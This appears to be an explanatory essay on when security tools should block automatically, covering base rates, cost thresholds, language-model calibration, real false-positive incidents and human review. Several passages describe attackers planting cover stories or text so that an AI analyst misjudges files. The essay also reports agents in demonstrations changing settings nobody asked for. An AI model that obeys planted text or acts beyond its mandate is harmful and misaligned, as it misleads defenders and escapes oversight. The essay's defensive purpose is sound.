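The share of alarms that are correct depends on the false positive rate, the detection rate (another name for recall) and the prevalence, which is the share of all items that are malicious:

share correct = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ [(prevalence × detection rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

Take one million files, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a tool that detects 95% of the malicious ones. It raises 950 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how it handles the 999,000 harmless files:

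| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

A false positive rate of 1% makes more than nine in ten alarms false here. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the tool caught all 1,000 malicious files at the same false positive rate, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct.

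In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this calculation to security alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be correct at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and only about 2% would be correct at a rate of one in 1,000.

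An alarm, like text addressed to AI analysts, is far more likely to indicate a real threat in a queue that other tools have already narrowed. A vendor's claim about how often its alarms are right therefore means little unless the vendor also states what share of the items scanned were malicious.

### The blocking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item is malicious, *C* the cost of a wrong block, and *L* the loss that a right block prevents. Blocking the item is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Blocking is cheaper when:

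1. (1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*
2. *C* < *p* × (*C* + *L*)
3. *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This is a standard result in decision theory. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold from the costs of false positives and false negatives. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be right. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a genuine one.

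Both costs depend on what would happen otherwise. If an analyst will look at the item within half an hour, a block prevents only the damage that the item would do in that half hour. The cost of a wrong block also stops growing once the analyst lifts it, provided that lifting it repairs the harm. With invented figures for a half-hour wait, the thresholds might be:

| Action | Cost of a wrong block (*C*) | Loss a right block prevents (*L*) | Block if *p* is above |
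|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one email attachment | $5 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | $40 | $4,000 | 1% |
| Block the payroll provider's address | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80% |
| Quarantine a system file on 10,000 laptops | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | 99% |

The last action is so disruptive because the laptops may not start without the file, and somebody then has to repair each one by hand.

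If 8.7% of a tool's alarms are correct, an alarm justifies holding an attachment or isolating a laptop, but not the other two actions. If 90.5% are correct, an alarm also justifies blocking the payroll provider's address. The accuracy a tool needs for automated blocking therefore depends on the action it would take.

Acting on alarms can be right even when most of them are false. Ulvila and Gaffney use figures from a 1998 test of intrusion detectors, which simulated an American air force base's network and included 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assume that ignoring an intrusion is 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Under that assumption, the best setting for one detector catches 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%. Only about 24% of its alarms would be correct, but responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of an intrusion is above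 0.2%, so the SOC should respond to every alarm.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the rule to alerts. It weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. In its simulation, which used fixed rules in place of human analysts, escalating every alert above 9% led to far lower losses than escalating only those above 70%. That result is close to inevitable when misses are weighted so heavily. The paper also adds a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even below the threshold. But it defines "uncertain" as a probability of 45% to 55%, so with a 9% threshold those alerts are already escalated and the safety rule never applies. An alert is a close call when its probability is near the threshold, which may be far from 50%.

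### Why a model's confidence is not that probability

The rule needs a calibrated probability. If a tool is calibrated, 20% of the items it rates as 20% likely to be malicious are in fact malicious, and the same holds at every other level. An AI analyst that returns "malicious, 95% confident" isn't necessarily calibrated.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behavioural cues. One signal can be well calibrated when another is not. Security products usually show stated confidence, because providers of commercial models often don't give customers the word probabilities.

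Stated confidence is much more reliable in some models than in others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability that each answer was right. It scored them by the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer.

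These scores show that a team can't assume a model is well calibrated just because it is recent or accurate. Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The scores are weak evidence about any current AI analyst, because the questions covered subjects such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

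Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A SOC most needs good probabilities on difficult files, because its other tools can classify the easy ones.

#### Ranking and recalibration

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it tends to be higher for the right items. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open problems in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The model had rated a problem it solved higher than one it didn't about 71% of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

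Even this ranking may not hold on other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unusual, narrow task, attributing answers to authors of different ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. A model may also give the same wrong verdict five times in a row, and *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of models that extract facts from threat reports, warns against treating consistency, useful ranking and calibration as the same thing.

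If the model ranks files well, a SOC can calibrate the confidence scores itself. It collects a few thousand of its own past files that it knows to be malicious or harmless, groups them by the model's stated confidence, and works out what percentage of each group was malicious. If 30% of the files marked "95% confident" were malicious, the SOC compares 30% with the threshold. Ling and Sheng describe a related method that tries different thresholds on past examples and keeps the one whose errors did the least total harm. This method requires an accurate ranking but not accurate probabilities.

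Neither method can fix a score that doesn't separate malicious items from harmless ones. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) tested a tool that judges snapshots of a computer's memory. Several harmless snapshots scored above 0.9, while one labelled as malware scored 0.009. The tool flagged 11 of 25 malicious snapshots and 5 of 16 harmless ones, so an alarm multiplied the odds of malware by only 1.41. If one snapshot in 1,000 were malicious, an alarm would raise the probability from 0.10% to 0.14%. The sample is very small, so the tool's true performance could be much better or worse.

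#### A change in prevalence

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is correct only when malicious files are as common as they were in the calibration set. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the probability to a different prevalence, which is easiest to use with odds. If half the files in a tool's calibration set were malicious, and the tool gives a new file a 95% probability of being malicious, the odds are 19 to 1. In a queue where only one file in 1,000 is malicious, the odds become 19 to 999, and the probability falls to 1.9%. In the table above, this is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify blocking the payroll provider. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of malware than a SOC's ordinary traffic, so correcting for prevalence will usually lower the probability.

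### When attackers choose the inputs

A benchmark's error rate is an average over its files, so it predicts performance on new files only if they resemble the old ones. An attacker has good reason to send files that don't. A tool that detects 95% of malware overall may detect none of one family. Once the malware's author discovers this, the SOC will see more of that family.

Recalibrating the blocking threshold on past files has the same weakness. Choi and colleagues planted cover stories in malware, which changed some verdicts to "benign" and lowered a model's confidence in others. A threshold chosen on last year's unaltered files doesn't account for either effect.

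An attacker may also want the SOC to block something harmless. The SOC's own software then does the damage, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the target. The log summary that falsely implicated a payroll computer could cause such a block, as could text planted in an open-source project to make it look malicious. An attacker could also make an attack appear to come from a business partner's address.

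A low threshold makes it easier for an attacker to cause false positives. A SOC that isolates a laptop at a probability of 1% will miss few attacks, but an attacker needs only weak false evidence to get a laptop isolated. This hardly matters for one laptop, but if the attacker can isolate every laptop in the sales department on the last day of the quarter, each wrong block costs more than $40. The threshold rule applies to each block separately, so the SOC also needs a limit on how many machines or accounts its software may block in an hour without approval.

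An organisation should also list the addresses, files and accounts it can't do without, and require approval before blocking any of them. These items must still trigger alarms, because otherwise an intruder would try to work through one of them.

### Wrong blocks that happened

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to detect a new threat to Windows XP. The update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file, as malicious, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team. Microsoft said that computers shut down, lost their network connection or crashed after McAfee's software quarantined the file.

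The problem affected the Kentucky state police, and several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries (Prince, 2010, *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*). McAfee said the update had passed its quality tests. The company put the share of corporate customers affected at 0.5% (Prince, 2010, *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*). Criminals quickly exploited the confusion, using malicious pages to push fake antivirus software. In one Google search about the problem, three of the first ten results were malicious.

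McAfee's software misjudged one file out of the huge number it had checked, but that file was on every Windows computer, so the mistake did far more harm than thousands of wrong verdicts on rare programs would have. A false positive rate measured on a collection of distinct files doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts every file equally. To estimate the harm from wrong blocks, a team has to count how many machines use each file and check whether those machines can run without it.

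Microsoft Defender has had several false positives in the past year or so:

- In November 2025 it raised false alarms about PowerShell, a standard Windows tool, and about svchost.exe, the file at the centre of McAfee's error. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) blames a faulty update and says that some webcams may have stopped working.
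- After an update on 30 April 2026, it flagged genuine root certificates from the company DigiCert. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust, and Defender removed them from some computers.
- On 2 September 2026 it blocked links to Google searches in emails and Teams messages. The incident lasted about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot (2026).

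The DigiCert case began with a real attack. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that somebody had compromised certificates used to sign programs, and that DigiCert revoked 60. Microsoft quickly added a rule to protect customers, but it was too broad and also matched genuine certificates. Nobody has suggested that the attackers intended this, but an attacker could deliberately misuse a trusted company's certificates to provoke a rule that blocks the company.

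Some organisations made the damage worse by taking the alerts as proof of an infection and rebuilding whole systems. Having people make the decision did not protect these organisations, because those people relied on the same wrong alerts.

These incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. News sites report a false positive that stops hospitals, but not one that delays a single program for an hour, and they rarely report correct blocks. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) warns users to be very careful before concluding that a detection is wrong, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. Someone other than the person whose file was blocked should therefore usually decide whether to release it.

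#### The scale of automated deployment

An update, rather than a verdict, caused CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024, though the outage often appears in lists of false positives. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the company's security software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The software then read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

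The outage still shows how far one automated change can spread before anyone stops it. A wrong verdict distributed the same way could reach just as many machines. CrowdStrike has since added more rollout stages, which it calls deployment rings, so an update must work on one group of machines before it goes to the next. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

### The case for speed

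Ransomware can encrypt a laptop's files while the alert about it waits in a queue. Antivirus products have quarantined files automatically for decades, and hardly anyone wants a person to approve each case, even after the McAfee error. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Prince that one incident was no reason to go back to fully testing every update. He recommended waiting a few hours to see whether others reported problems, or at least installing the update on one standard machine and restarting it.

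Waiting also carries risk. Jason Miller, of the software company Shavlik, noted that antivirus companies often release several updates a day and that machines stay vulnerable to the newest malware until they get them. Waiting is riskier now that AI speeds up attackers' work. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, interviewed in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), said that AI is reducing the time teams have to install patches. Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, less time than passes between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

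Kaye's own team has a person review every conclusion before release. That makes sense for a threat report, because readers lose little if it arrives a day later, but it is weak evidence that a person should review every block in advance.

The workload is also an argument against having analysts review every alarm. If the million files in the earlier example arrive every day and each alarm takes five minutes to check, the tool with a 1% false positive rate creates about 910 hours of work a day, enough for about 114 full-time analysts. With a 0.01% false positive rate, 11 analysts would be enough.

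In many cases a SOC can block first and review afterwards. The review takes the same analyst time in either order, so the choice depends on what happens during the wait. Blocking first is better when *p*, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm from a mistaken block and *L* is the harm from leaving a real threat unblocked, both counted only until the analyst arrives. Isolating an employee's laptop while she sleeps does almost no harm, while an intruder could have eight hours before anyone looks. A SOC without a night shift therefore has good reason to let software isolate laptops at night on fairly weak evidence. Isolating an online shop's server requires stronger evidence, because customers may be using it at night.

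None of this justifies an automated action that nobody can undo. If software deletes the only copy of a file, reviewers can later determine that the deletion was wrong, but they can't reverse it.

### What human reviewers miss

Human review has two well-known weaknesses. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The other is alert fatigue, in which people who handle too many alarms, especially false ones, lose attention and dismiss alarms they should investigate.

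The best evidence on automation bias in this field comes from Bono's phishing trial, where the AI agent's false reassurance misled analysts far more than its false alarms did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, analysts are fairly good at stopping a wrong block but bad at catching a wrong clearance, so having them review disruptive blocks in advance uses them where they are most reliable.

But each analyst in that trial sorted only 25 emails. In a queue where nine in ten alarms are false, alert fatigue may be the greater danger. Axelsson drew on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would have completely lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old advice for burglars to break in while a building is in normal use, because guards used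 to false alarms will react more slowly. An attacker can create the same conditions on a network by setting off harmless alarms for a week before the real attack.

Later research on SOCs, which Chowdhury and Tanvir summarise, also links noisy alarms and heavy workloads to worse decisions. Most of it relies on interviews and surveys, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an analyst can handle before review stops working.

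#### Files that nobody reviews

A SOC that reviews only proposed blocks will not find the tool's false negatives, no matter how skilled its reviewers are or how much time they have. In the example of one million files, these are the 50 malicious files that the tool misses.

The high accuracy of "benign" verdicts can hide this problem. With a false positive rate of 1%, the tool clears 989,060 files, and more than 99.99% of them are harmless, mostly because malware is rare. A tool that called every file benign would be right 99.9% of the time without catching any malware.

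#### Summaries that pass on errors

A reviewer who reads only the model's summary has no independent evidence. In the failed-login test, for example, an analyst asked to approve isolating the payroll computer would have read a clear story and sensible-looking advice, and would probably have agreed.

The approval screen should therefore show the original record first and clearly mark the fields that the attacker could write. For the most disruptive actions, the reviewer could also record a judgement before seeing the model's verdict. This takes longer but should reduce automation bias. A reviewer who can't read a file's decompiled code will still depend on the summary, so that file needs a more skilled reviewer or a different kind of evidence, such as a sandbox record.

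### Matching the safeguard to the action

Take the invoice viewer that an employee downloaded. If a model calls it malicious, software can hold the file on that one laptop at once. If a second detector agrees, software can isolate the laptop. If the same file turns out to be on 4,000 other machines, a person should decide before anyone removes it from them. This is a graduated response, in which more disruptive actions require better evidence. It combines several safeguards:

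| Safeguard | How it helps | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible hold | Makes a wrong block cheaper | Delayed work, and somebody to release the file | Harm that the hold itself causes |
| Agreement from another detector | Makes each block more likely to be right | Malware that only one detector catches gets through | Mistakes that both detectors make |
| Approval for costly actions | Stops some of the most expensive wrong blocks | Analysts' time, and damage during the wait | Everything the tool cleared |
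| Sampling of cleared items | Finds some false negatives and estimates their number | Analysts' time | Most individual false negatives |

#### Reversible holds

A hold is the best first response for most files because it stops the file from running and limits the harm from a mistake. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. A hold improves on simply waiting for more evidence, because malware can keep working during the wait unless the SOC holds the file.

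A hold is reversible only if somebody can release the file quickly. In November 2026 a software developer posted *Official route to request Defender detection review* on a Microsoft forum. Defender had quarantined two of the developer's new programs, and Microsoft's review site wouldn't accept a request without a copy of the file. The only copies were in quarantine, and nobody had recorded their hashes. The developer didn't claim to know that the detection was wrong. Blocking software should save the hash, the evidence and a safe copy before it acts.

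McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe rather than deleting it, but the damage began immediately because Windows needed the file. Quarantining a file that the operating system needs belongs with the disruptive actions.

#### Agreement from another detector

A second detector can make blocks much more accurate if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 1%, and the SOC blocks a file only when both flag it. In the example with one million files, they agree on about 902 malicious files and 100 harmless ones, so 90% of the blocks are correct, up from 8.7%. However, the number of malicious files the SOC doesn't block rises from 50 to about 98. The SOC can avoid much of that increase by holding any file that either detector flags and reserving stronger action for files that both flag.

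The benefit shrinks quickly if the detectors make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flags half of the harmless files that the first one flags, the SOC blocks 4,995 harmless files, and only 15% of its blocks are correct. Two language models that read the same strings are likely to share many mistakes, as are two products that copy verdicts from the same database. Pairing a model with a signature check or a sandbox record works much better.

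#### Approval for costly actions

Human review is most valuable when a wrong block would do serious harm, be hard to undo or affect many users or systems. The software that carries out the action should require a reviewer's approval, because the model can't be relied on to trigger the review. In the GhostJacking demonstrations, the agents changed settings that nobody had asked them to change.

Approval works better in stages. After a person approves the removal of a file from 4,000 machines, software can remove it from ten and check that they still start and connect to the network before continuing with the rest. This applies CrowdStrike's ring system to verdicts. It would probably have exposed McAfee's mistake on the first few computers, while delaying the rest by perhaps an hour.

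A refusal provides no probability at all, so it can justify a brief hold but not a costly block.

#### Sampling of cleared items

Random sampling is a poor way to find individual false negatives. The tool in the example misses one malicious file for roughly every 20,000 it clears. An analyst who checks 1,000 cleared files at random has about a 5% chance of finding a malicious one.

Random checks are better at revealing a sudden failure. If attackers found a cover story that raised the number of missed files from 50 to 500, the same daily sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, rising to about 97% over a week. A SOC can also check cleared files that another detector flagged, that arrived shortly before an incident, or that run on important servers. These targeted checks should find more malware per hour, but only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate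 of how much the tool misses.

A tool could also clear fewer files in the first place. *When Benign Is Unverified* argues for abstention-first triage, in which a tool withholds its verdict when the evidence is too weak. This helps only if the tool abstains on the items it would otherwise get wrong. The tool in that study abstained on two of 43 memory snapshots and called 14 malicious ones benign. A SOC can't rely on the model to judge when to abstain, so ordinary software should withhold a "benign" verdict whenever a required check is missing, such as a completed sandbox run or a verified signature.
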